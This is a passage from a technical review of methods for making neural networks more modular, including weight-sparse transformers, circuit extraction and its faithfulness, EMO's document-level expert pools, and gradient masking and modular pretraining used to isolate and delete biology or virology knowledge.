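Shi and colleagues found similar task-selective parts in experiments with logical rules, images of digits and a small transformer, but again judged them by relative accuracy. They kept the hidden layers of the main network at 300 units throughout, so the experiments can't show whether extra width would reduce the drop in performance.

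### Modules that no single unit reveals

M detects separation only when it lines up with individual weights. Suppose one task needs a number s, another needs t, and two units carry s + t and s − t. Silencing either unit harms both tasks, but a later layer can recover s by adding the two signals and t by subtracting them. The tasks then depend on separate directions in the layer's activity, or on separate subspaces if each task needs several directions.

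In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla searched for such subspaces in 256-unit recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks from the same family as the 20 used in the wiring-length experiments. One task required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another required reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They removed the part assigned to each task in turn. Their index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the difference is negative.

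In networks with tanh units, whose output flattens out at both ends, removing groups of units gave an index of 0.00. The index rose to 0.37 when the activity was first rotated, and to 0.47 when it was also stretched and skewed. Networks with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLUs, scored 0.59 without any of these transformations. Both kinds were more than 95% accurate on all 11 tasks, so networks with and without specialised units could do the tasks about equally well.

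Control experiments count against the possibility that the search is flexible enough to find modules anywhere. In ten other networks, which judged either motion or colour, the learned subspaces had an average index of 0.26. Random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and transformations fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01.

The rise in M under an L1 penalty therefore has two possible explanations. The penalty may have removed computation that the rules shared, which could reduce accuracy. Or the rules may already have used separate subspaces, and the penalty only aligned them with individual units, which need not reduce accuracy. L1 can do this because its value, unlike that of the squared penalty, changes when signals are rotated. Searching for subspaces in networks trained with and without the penalty would help distinguish the two explanations, but Shi and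 colleagues scored only individual weights.

The result may also depend on the choice to base M on units' effects on the outputs. Lange and colleagues found that grouping units by these effects gave quite different modules from grouping them by their responses to inputs, even in the same layer of the same network.

Some pairs of tasks do not separate even under a more flexible measure. When one task was the other with a delay added, the best index that Saha and colleagues found at any setting was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. Results were nearly the same when both tasks used the same comparison but one also required the network to ignore some of its input. The rules ab and a(a + b) may overlap in a similar way. Motion and colour did separate, but they still shared some of what they relied on, since removing everything outside their two subspaces lowered accuracy on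 both from 87% to 72%.

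## Transformers with most weights set to zero

An L1 penalty removes some weights but also shrinks the rest. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead limited the number of nonzero weights (the L0 norm). This limit does not penalize the size of the remaining weights. The team also measured its models' loss across a wide range of sizes and sparsity levels.

### Keeping only the largest weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2, and most have eight layers. They learn to predict the next token of Python code. After every training step, the algorithm keeps the same fraction of weights in each matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in these models has a few dozen connections, compared with thousands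 in an ordinary model.

Training starts with all the weights and steadily lowers the number of nonzero weights over the first half of the run. The algorithm still calculates updates for weights at zero, so a weight can return, but only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. Gao and colleagues suspect that their method explores different arrangements of the zeros inefficiently. They also tried replacing the fixed limit with a smooth penalty that approximates the L0 norm. The loss was slightly higher at every sparsity level, and strong penalties often set all the weights to zero, much like the collapse in the small iris network trained with an L1 penalty.

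The limit on nonzero weights doesn't apply to one part of the model, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The table helps predict each token from the one before it, so the sparse weights don't have to store how often one token follows another. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries, more than four times the 0.9 million nonzero weights of the smallest models. The counts of nonzero weights therefore leave out a good deal of what the models have learned.

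### From a task to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks to measure how entangled a model is. Each task is a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must choose between one closing bracket and two, depending on whether a list is nested. In a third, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

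For each task, the researchers search for the smallest circuit that can still do it. They search over nodes, each of which is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to). Every node has a switch, and training sets the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off is held at its average value over the training data. The target task loss is 0.15, which means that the circuit gives the right token a geometric mean probability of about 86%.

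Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that join the remaining nodes. Someone would have to explain every edge to understand the circuit completely. They take the geometric mean of the edge counts across tasks, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer turns the opening quotation mark into two signals, one marking its presence and one its type. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

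Counting edges favours sparse models partly because they have fewer connections to count. If 50 nodes in a circuit read from 50 others, a dense matrix joins them with 2,500 edges, while a matrix with one nonzero weight in 100, placed at random, joins them with about 25. Some of the reduction may therefore reflect connections that training had already removed, as with the smaller circuits under the cluster penalty.

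*Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) is an independent replication that measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and compared their circuits on three language tasks. On the two tasks that involved choosing the right pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits. On the third, deciding whether a sentence should end with a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The advantage of sparse models is therefore not just a result of counting edges, though it varies between tasks.

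### The frontier

In their main comparison, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same pretraining loss, the loss on predicting ordinary code. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller, and this ratio was roughly the same whatever task loss the circuits had to reach. A transformer can thus have much smaller circuits with no increase in pretraining loss if it is larger and uses more compute.

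Gao and colleagues then varied the number of nonzero weights and the total number of weights separately. Their chart covers models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of totals between roughly 10 million and 1 billion. Pretraining losses range from about 0.9 to 1.3, and average circuit sizes from about 500 to 4,000 edges. The variation in loss is substantial, since a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 41% at a loss of 0.9 and about 27% at 1.3 (again in the geometric mean).

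| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | rises | falls |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | falls | falls |
| More training tokens, same model | falls | generally rises |

At a fixed total size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes a model's circuits smaller but raises its loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of layers improves the whole trade-off curve.

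Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits, with no general improvement in the frontier. This is surprising, because more data should ease the trade-off if separation mainly deprives each task of examples. The paper offers no explanation, but longer training may add refinements to each ability, which the search then includes in the circuit.

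Sparse models' higher loss doesn't seem to come from losing particular abilities. Tokens that were hard for a dense model tended to be hard for a sparse one too. The correlation between their per-token losses was 0.93, close to the 0.94 between two dense models trained from different starting points.

Milder sparsity may reduce performance only slightly. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models at five sparsity levels, with three random starts at each, and accuracy remained strong when 75% of the weights were zero. But the share of nonzero weights at that level was still 250 times the share in OpenAI's sparsest models.

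Smaller circuits also aren't simpler in every respect. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues restricted each node in a circuit to two values, like an on/off switch. The results were noisy, but at a fixed total size, circuits from models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated this restriction better. The sparser models may use fewer connections and rely more on the exact strength of each signal.

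### Why width helps

A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has more places to put them. If K of N possible weights are nonzero and K is much smaller than N, specifying which ones takes about

K × (log₂(N/K) + 1.44) bits

Gao and colleagues roughly estimate the number of bits needed to specify which weights are nonzero as L0 × log N, where L0 is the number K of nonzero weights and N is the total number of weights. For a model with 1 million nonzero weights out of 100 million, specifying their positions takes about 8.1 million bits. Doubling the width quadruples the total to 400 million weights and raises the requirement to about 10.1 million bits. Each doubling of width adds two bits per nonzero weight, even though the number of weights that can carry a signal stays the same.

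The loss can fall because a wider model allows more arrangements of the nonzero weights. It can represent everything the narrower model could, by leaving the extra units unused, and many other functions besides. But training may not find the better arrangements, and this flexibility can't be the only reason that width helps. In the earlier image experiment with a fixed number of weights, the zeros stayed in random places throughout training, yet accuracy still rose with width up to a point.

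Circuits shrink when a model has more units but the same number of connections. Doubling the number of units then halves the average number of connections per unit, which gives each unit less opportunity to combine unrelated signals. The extra units also make combining them less necessary. Here, width improves the trade-off without adding any nonzero weights, unlike in the block-diagonal example, where widening a divided layer restores its original number of weights.

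However, the limit on nonzero weights discourages separate copies of shared features, as the L1 and wiring-length penalties do. A wider model has more units, but connections are still scarce, so even a very wide sparse model won't necessarily divide into one module per task.

### The price in compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more compute, in both training and use, than a dense model of similar ability. This is by far the largest penalty for separation in any of the experiments so far, and it doesn't show up when models are compared only at equal pretraining loss.

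Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. The H100, a chip widely used for AI, has special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations per second. The rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Zeros scattered at random break up the blocks, so a program that skips them has to use the slower part. Because of this 16-fold difference in speed, skipping zeros could save time only when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, even if nothing else slowed the program down. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it saved time when fewer than 1% were nonzero.

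Training these models is harder to speed up than running them. The algorithm has to compute an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which zeros should become nonzero, so this part of the calculation stays as large as in a dense model. The optimiser also keeps running averages for every weight, and attempts to keep fewer of them made training worse. Finally, the models start out dense, and many neurons end up doing nothing.

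Better code could narrow the gap. Drori's training code runs about three times as fast as OpenAI's. But Gao and colleagues argue that matrices with scattered zeros can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on hardware designed for them, because the chip needs extra space for the wiring that sends each weight to the right place.

Wider models also use more compute, which complicates the finding that width improves the frontier. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the compute per token in the current implementation, even when the number of nonzero weights stays fixed. The total number of weights varies about a hundredfold across the chart, so the widest models probably used far more compute than the narrowest. Gao and colleagues don't compare the models at equal compute.

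A narrow model could use the same compute as a wide one by training on more tokens, but in their experiments extra tokens generally made circuits larger and didn't improve the frontier. For sparse models, additional compute is therefore probably better used on width than on data, at least near the sizes they tested.

If the dense model's loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, as in the earlier illustration, 100 times the compute would lower its loss by about 21%, and 1,000 times would lower it by about 29%. At equal compute, the sparse model would therefore have a much higher loss than the dense model, and widening it further wouldn't remove the inefficiency.

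Gao and colleagues also report difficulty scaling past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. The largest count on their chart, 14.8 million, is about an eighth of the number of weights in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, from 2020, but don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

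### Whether the circuits are real

The frontier's vertical axis depends on the search that finds the circuits, and Drori argues that this search can produce small circuits that don't reflect how the full model works.

One test used a nonsense task in which the target word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, though neither word fits the sentence. The search still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy. It used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the normal pronoun task, but there was no reason to expect the model to contain such a circuit. The search can assemble a new ability from existing parts by choosing which nodes to switch off.

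Another test used new prompts. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the 77 circuits that passed the search's accuracy threshold were almost always wrong. These circuits used the shortcut, which can't be the full model's main method.

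A difference in method may explain some of this. Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. Zeros usually gave much smaller circuits, but Drori now suspects that averages would have been more faithful, with a circuit of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit from the full model. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits contain parts that the model needs.

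These results cast more doubt on the absolute circuit sizes than on the comparison between sparse and dense models, since both kinds of model went through the same search. But a search can exploit one kind of model more easily than the other, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a method that tests circuits more strictly.

### Small circuits can still overlap

Two tasks can have small circuits that mostly overlap, so small circuits alone don't make tasks functionally separate. Gao and colleagues measured the damage to a circuit's own task but not to the other 19 tasks, and they don't report how much the circuits overlap.

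They report that concepts, especially in the more complex tasks, are often spread over several nodes that also serve other tasks, though much less than in dense models. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 presumably matter for something else. The channels that count brackets have 283 such connections.

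Removing a single node can show how widely the model depends on it. When the researchers zeroed the signal that the string circuit uses to search for quotation marks, the loss over ordinary code rose by about 0.00015 per token. Zeroing a node that amplifies the signal for nesting depth raised it by 0.004, about 27 times as much. Neither figure shows which tasks the model did worse on, and the second may be larger simply because nesting depth matters more often.

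*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the overlap between circuits for different tasks in dense models, which gives a baseline that any future measurement in sparse models will need. It used the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that belong to either. For circuits made of individual neurons, the index was at most 0.19 in the main comparison, except for two closely related sets of science questions, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56. For circuits made of larger components, the index was much higher, and one pair of tasks had identical circuits.

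Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.19 share about 32% of their neurons, which is more than a reader might assume from the index. Even so, many pairs of tasks in dense models use mostly different neurons. Low overlap between a sparse model's circuits would therefore show that sparsity had separated them only if the overlap was clearly lower than in a dense model under the same search.

### One weight at a time

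Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each individual weight matters, without choosing tasks or searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short computer programs to describe those places. One weight, for instance, mattered mainly around verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

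A good description of a weight covers the text where the weight matters and leaves out the rest. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the description applies removes 0.0008 of that increase, the description has a recovery of 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else removes 0.0002, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.8. A weight passes if its description scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

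The strictest version of the test required a reliably high average score on ten new pieces of text:

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one had about six times the share of interpretable weights. Sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, which suggests that the gap is not just due to sparse models' weights having larger individual effects, which are easier to measure.

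The test covers only feed-forward weights, and most of them failed it even in the sparse models. A weight with a simple description may also serve more than one task. For example, a weight that matters around speech verbs could help with both punctuation and the choice of the next pronoun. The result therefore supports the claim that sparse models are less entangled, but it does not show that they have separate modules.

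### Cheaper ways to get sparse circuits

Since dense models take so much less compute to train, several teams have tried to obtain sparse circuits from them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model next to an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. The bridges make the dense model easier to study, but they don't change its connections.

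*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains a pretrained dense model to make its attention sparse while preserving its original loss. The resulting circuits are orders of magnitude smaller than those in dense models. The method adds sparsity with almost no drop in performance, but only in the parts of the model that move information between tokens.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a trained weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. This adds a layer of units between the two matrices, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The product can approximate a dense matrix because each input reaches many outputs through the new units. If every input connects to 30 of these units and each unit connects to 30 outputs, one input can influence up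 to 900 outputs. The method fits the two sparse matrices to reproduce the original matrix's outputs on a small sample of text, so the errors fall mostly on signals that rarely occur.

In tests that replaced a single matrix, Yan and colleagues' method matched the loss of rival methods using less than 1% as much data, and it typically needed fewer connections to account for a task. The largest model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion parameters, far more than any weight-sparse model trained from scratch. Replacing all the attention and feed-forward matrices at once is harder because the errors accumulate. They did this only in GPT-2 small, which has 48 such matrices, and retrained the nonzero values to limit the errors.

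The decomposition sacrifices little performance, partly because it imposes a much weaker constraint than sparse training does. It keeps the function the dense model has already learned, including any mixing of tasks, and describes it with simpler parts. A path through a few sparse units can still carry signals for several tasks, and the 900 outputs in the example remain connected to the same input.

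## Language models trained with separable parts

Weight-sparse training limits how many connections a model has. Two other methods instead restrict which parts of a language model can process a document, or which parts can learn from it. Researchers have used these methods to train models with billions of parameters from scratch.

### One pool of experts per document

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward part consists of many small networks called experts. For every token, a router gives each expert a probability, and only the few experts with the highest probabilities process the token. In ordinary models, nobody can pick out the experts for a subject such as medicine, because experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions, proper names or definite articles. Any document contains all of these, so it uses most of the experts.

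*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changed this by adding one rule. During training, the model averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. The router must then choose every token's experts from this pool. The pool can differ between documents. The rule needs no subject labels, because most documents stay on one subject.

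The paper's main model has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for any token. Each layer has 127 experts to choose from, plus one that is always on, and each token uses eight. The pool size d limits how many experts the tokens in a document can draw on, which controls how modular the model becomes. If d were 8, all the tokens in a document would have to use the same eight experts, and if d were 127, the limit would have no effect.

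A model trained with a fixed pool size did worse when it could use all its experts. In a trial with d = 32, the model scored 36.6% with 32 experts on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. With all its experts it scored 33.6%, compared with 37.5% for a standard model trained on the same amount of data. Much of that shortfall came from the mismatch between training and testing, since a little fine-tuning raised the full model's score to 37.4%. Wang and colleagues therefore drew d at random for each document, from 8 to 127. The full model then scored 38.1%, and its score with 32 experts rose from 36.6% to 37.0%.

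A random pool is also a much weaker constraint, because it contains about 67 experts on average and a typical document can still use half of all the experts. Wang and colleagues didn't train models with different ranges of d, so their results give only one point on the trade-off between modularity and performance.

### Why the load must be balanced globally

Mixture-of-experts models need a second loss term that stops the router from sending everything to a few favourites. For n experts, it is

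balance loss = n × Σ f_i × P_i

where f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. When all the experts are equally busy, the sum comes to 1.

Training programs usually calculate this loss separately on each processor, which holds only a few documents at a time. This conflicts with the pool rule. Suppose a processor holds a single document that uses 32 of the 127 experts equally and gives the others no probability. The balance loss is then 127 × 32 × (1/32)², or about 4. With the coefficient of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues used, this adds about 0.4 to the total loss, compared with 0.1 for a perfectly even load. The model can reduce this penalty only by spreading the document over more experts.

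They solved the problem by calculating f_i over the documents on all the processors together. Training was unstable with the usual local calculation. If the documents use different pools and, overall, use every expert equally, each f_i is 1/127. The sum is then 1 however strongly any one document concentrates on its own pool, because the probabilities P_i add up to 1. The balance loss therefore encourages different documents to use different experts without penalizing a document for keeping to one pool.

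### What the full model loses

Wang and colleagues compared EMO with a standard model of the same design at two amounts of training data. MC9 is the average score on nine multiple-choice tests, and Gen5 is the average score on five tests with written answers. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Test | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion | Gap | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion | Gap |
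|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC9 | 60.1 | 59.1 | −1.0 | 63.9 | 63.1 | −0.8 |
| Gen5 | 51.0 | 49.2 | −1.8 | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| MMLU | 37.5 | 38.1 | +0.6 | 42.4 | 42.8 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | −0.3 | 19.3 | 18.5 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 5.2 | 4.2 | −1.0 | 13.9 | 12.0 | −1.9 |

The full EMO model scores below the full standard model on four of the five suites at both training-set sizes, although the paper describes the two as matching. The average gap grows from 0.7 points to 1.0 with more data, and only the gap on MC9 narrows. The gap on GSM8K nearly doubles in points but falls from 19% to 14% of the standard model's score.

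Each gap is small enough to be chance. The gap on GSM8K, for example, is 1.9 points on a test of 1,319 questions, and each kind of model was trained only once at each size. But the gaps look more alike when converted into training data. If the standard model's scores rose by the same amount with every doubling of the data between 130 billion and 1 trillion tokens, it would have reached EMO's final score with 63% to 66% of the tokens on all four suites where EMO is behind. On MMLU, it would have needed about 18% more tokens than EMO. These estimates are rough because they use only two points per curve, and all the scores come from the same pair of models. Still, saying that EMO learns about a third more slowly on most tests is more informative than saying that it matches the standard model.

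More data therefore did no more to remove the cost here than it did in the weight-sparse transformers.

### What a quarter of the experts can do

In return, EMO can work with only a small share of its experts. For each group of subjects in MMLU, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by the probability the router gave them on sample questions, kept the top ones in each layer and deleted the rest. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's score by about one point and the standard model's by about ten. Keeping 12.5% lowered EMO's score by about three points and the standard model's by 15.

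Guessing gets 25% of MMLU questions right, so these differences are larger than they sound. With a quarter of its experts, EMO scored 41.4%, keeping 92% of its margin over guessing. A ten-point fall would leave the standard model with 43% of its margin. A better method of choosing which experts to keep helped the standard model when it kept many, but its scores still dropped sharply when it kept fewer.

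In the runs with 130 billion tokens, 32 experts taken from EMO also did at least as well as a model trained from scratch with only 32 experts, except on the "other" category of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which collects questions that fit no subject group. The model trained from scratch did better on these questions, presumably because they draw on many pools at once. Wang and colleagues leave this category out of their averages because, they argue, it doesn't test the use of experts for one subject.

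The rule can also be imposed late, by training the standard model with document pools for a final 50 billion tokens after its first 1 trillion. With all its experts, the resulting model scored 42.3% on MMLU and 13.0% on GSM8K, so its loss on mathematics was about half of EMO's. But keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO.

All these tests measure whether a group of experts is enough for its own subject. Functional separation also requires that deleting the group leaves other subjects intact, and the paper proposes such deletion but doesn't test it. Some evidence suggests it might work. When the researchers compared how strongly 24 kinds of web document activated each expert, most pairs of kinds had a similarity above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. But every subject also relies on the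 same attention parts and the same always-active expert, so deleting one group of experts would not remove everything the model knows about its subject.

### Confining a subject to its own weights

The other method, selective gradient masking, is meant for deleting a subject from a model. Shilov and colleagues used it to put knowledge of biology into a small set of reserved parameters. The method treats training texts in three ways.

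When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, the whole network makes the predictions. The training algorithm then calculates an update for every weight but sets the updates outside the reserved set to zero, so only the reserved weights change.

During training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero while the model makes predictions on some of the articles that are clearly about other subjects, so the rest of the network has to learn to predict that text without them. All remaining articles train the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

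With this method, the researcher chooses how many weights to reserve and which updates to block, instead of setting λ. In the main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where 3.7% of the text was labelled as biology. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each of 16 layers, for a total of about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7% of the model.

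They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other also without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table again uses the compute measure, which is the percentage of its compute that an ordinary model could do without and still match the listed model. A negative number means that the ordinary model would have needed more compute.

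| Model | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology articles left out | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Neighbouring articles left out too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective masking, reserved weights deleted | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The slowdown on general knowledge looks modest relative to the ordinary model, at 5% or 6% (the paper gives both figures). It is larger relative to the filtered models, which did better than the ordinary model because they used the compute saved on biology to train more on everything else. Compared with the model trained on everything except the biology articles, selective masking reached the general knowledge of a run with about 14% less compute (0.95/1.10 is 0.86).

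### The cost to neighbouring subjects

Performance worsened far more in medicine, chemistry and the environment than in history or geography. Filtering out biology also causes 7 points of the 38%. Those points come from losing cross-task transfer, which would happen with any method of removing biology.

The other 31 percentage points probably arise because related text also trains the reserved weights. Once labelled articles have trained these weights on cells and genes, the weights also help to predict a medical article that mentions cells, so that article trains them further. Shilov and colleagues observed this effect in a separate model, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. Spanish text mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, even without masking. If the same happened in the Wikipedia model, deleting the reserved weights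 would also remove some medical knowledge.

The full 38% counts as damage if the goal is a good medical model without dangerous biology. For someone who wants no biology left in the model, losing the biology in medical articles is intended. Selective masking left the model worse at biology than either kind of filtering did at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects.

Even with the reserved weights in place, the model was also worse at biology, only as good as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The small module, which learned almost alone, never became competent at biology, so this version is of little use to a developer who wants to offer biology capabilities to some users and withhold them from others.

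A looser version reserved four times as many feed-forward units and let biology articles update the shared table that turns tokens into numbers and the shared output matrices of the feed-forward parts. Before deletion, the slowdown on biology fell from 85% to 30%. The slowdown on neighbouring subjects was 3%, and general knowledge was about 1% better than in the ordinary model. After deletion, the slowdown on biology was 88% instead of 99%, so more biology remained in the shared weights. The penalties produce the same trade-off, but here it depends on which weights biology articles can update. Because the module also grew, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sharing and how much from size.

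### The original version of gradient routing

Selective masking refines an older method. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general idea of deciding which data may update which part of a network, but its way of blocking updates slowed training much more than selective masking does.

The two methods block learning at different points. A training algorithm calculates updates by working backwards from the last layer to the first. Each unit passes back a signal about how a change in its output would affect the loss, and earlier layers combine these signals to calculate their own updates. Cloud and colleagues blocked the signal at the units they wanted to protect. This stopped the weights leading into those units from changing, but it also removed the units' contribution to the updates for every earlier layer, including those for the reserved weights.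 The weights leading out of the protected units could still change, so some of the subject leaked into them. Selective masking calculates all the signals correctly and then discards the unwanted updates.

Shilov and colleagues ran the older version on the same Wikipedia task. By the end of training, it had progressed about as far as the model trained without biology articles had after 20% of its training, so it needed about five times the compute to reach the same point. Selective masking lost about 5% relative to the ordinary model.

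Cloud and colleagues' own largest test also shows how heavily the rest of a network can depend on the reserved part. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by about 1.7 on virology texts and by 1.9 on ordinary web text, which the deletion should not have affected. A short round of training on web text repaired most of the damage. After the researchers had also retrained the model on two virology texts, its loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology, but only 0.03 higher on web text. Unlike selective masking, this method did not train the model to work without the reserved units before deleting them.

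The drop in performance also depends on how much data the rule keeps away from the shared weights. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues found that the loss on the retained stories rose in proportion to the amount of text routed elsewhere. Selective masking fits the same pattern, though the comparisons differ in other ways. In the bilingual model, where Spanish made up 60% of the tokens and nearly all of it was labelled, the final loss on English was the same as a filtered model reached 80% of the way through its training. This is a slowdown of about 20%, compared with 5% when biology was 3.7% of the text.

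### Leakage and model size

Labels are never perfect, so some text on the unwanted subject will train the whole network. Shilov and colleagues measured how much of it ends up in the weights that stay. They define leakage as

leakage = (labelled-free equivalent) / (unlabelled tokens on the subject)

where the equivalent is the number of tokens on that subject from which an ordinary model would have learned as much. A filter that misses some Spanish text has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns everything it can from whatever gets through.

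In the bilingual model with 64 million parameters, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage, which is the ratio of these two token counts, was therefore about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

Leakage fell steadily across four model sizes, from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that the method separates knowledge better as models grow. The trend is encouraging, but it has more than one possible cause, because the larger models were wider and deeper and trained on about eight times as much text. A larger reserve was evidently not the reason, since the number of reserved units stayed at 64 per layer and their share of the feed-forward units fell from 12.5% to about 3%.

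The ratio is also biased towards larger models because its denominator grows with the amount of training text. If models of every size retained the equivalent of the same number of Spanish tokens, leakage would still fall about eightfold over this range. A low ratio can therefore hide how much knowledge a model retains, which is what matters to someone who wants the subject removed.

### Up to five billion parameters

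Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, applied the approach to much larger models. They added several small modules to each feed-forward part, one for each subject they might want to switch off. The original part, the core, is always active. A text about virology passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but it updates the core and other shared weights only with a set probability. Raising this probability makes the model better at the subject but less modular.

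In the main test, models with 800 million parameters learned from 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With any one module switched on, the model performed almost as well as a separate model trained only on the general data and that module's subject. It also nearly matched an ordinary model trained on everything when both were tested on the general data. Replacing it with separate models trained on filtered data would have taken five training runs instead of one.

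The method compared best with filtering when labels were missing. When half of the training data was unlabelled, a model with the modules switched off did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Filtered models did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

Roland and colleagues then repeated the main comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data along with model size. At every size, performance on the general data and on virology, the subject they kept, stayed close to that of filtered models. The deficit on the removed subjects grew with size, as it did for filtered models. The performance lost to separation therefore showed no sign of growing over this hundredfold range. The evidence is weaker at the two largest sizes, because each had only a single run and the virology result at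 5 billion parameters was unexpectedly good, which the researchers attribute to their training settings.

Two features of the design keep the loss in performance small. The four subjects together made up only 1% of the data, so the rule hardly restricted what the core could learn. The modules were also added to a core as large as the ordinary model's feed-forward part. Each of the four modules had 49 million parameters, so the separated model was about a quarter larger in total, although it used only one module at a time in most tests.

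These comparisons also report a single score for the general data, averaged over web text, code and papers of every kind. If the method harmed general biology as much as selective masking harmed medicine, that average could easily fail to show it.

### Separating a model that already exists

A later experiment on models with 26 to 35 billion parameters clearly shows that hidden drawback. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) started from three finished mixture-of-experts models and tried to move hazardous knowledge into new experts that a developer could delete before release.

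The researchers added eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the model used much more for hazardous texts than for general ones. In further training, hazardous texts could update only the new experts, and general texts could use and update only the old ones. Extra loss terms trained the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts. After deleting the new experts, the researchers also used an existing unlearning method to scramble the remaining experts' responses to hazardous text.

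The table shows the results for biology. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, original | WMDP-Bio, experts deleted | MMLU, original | MMLU, with new experts | MMLU, experts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
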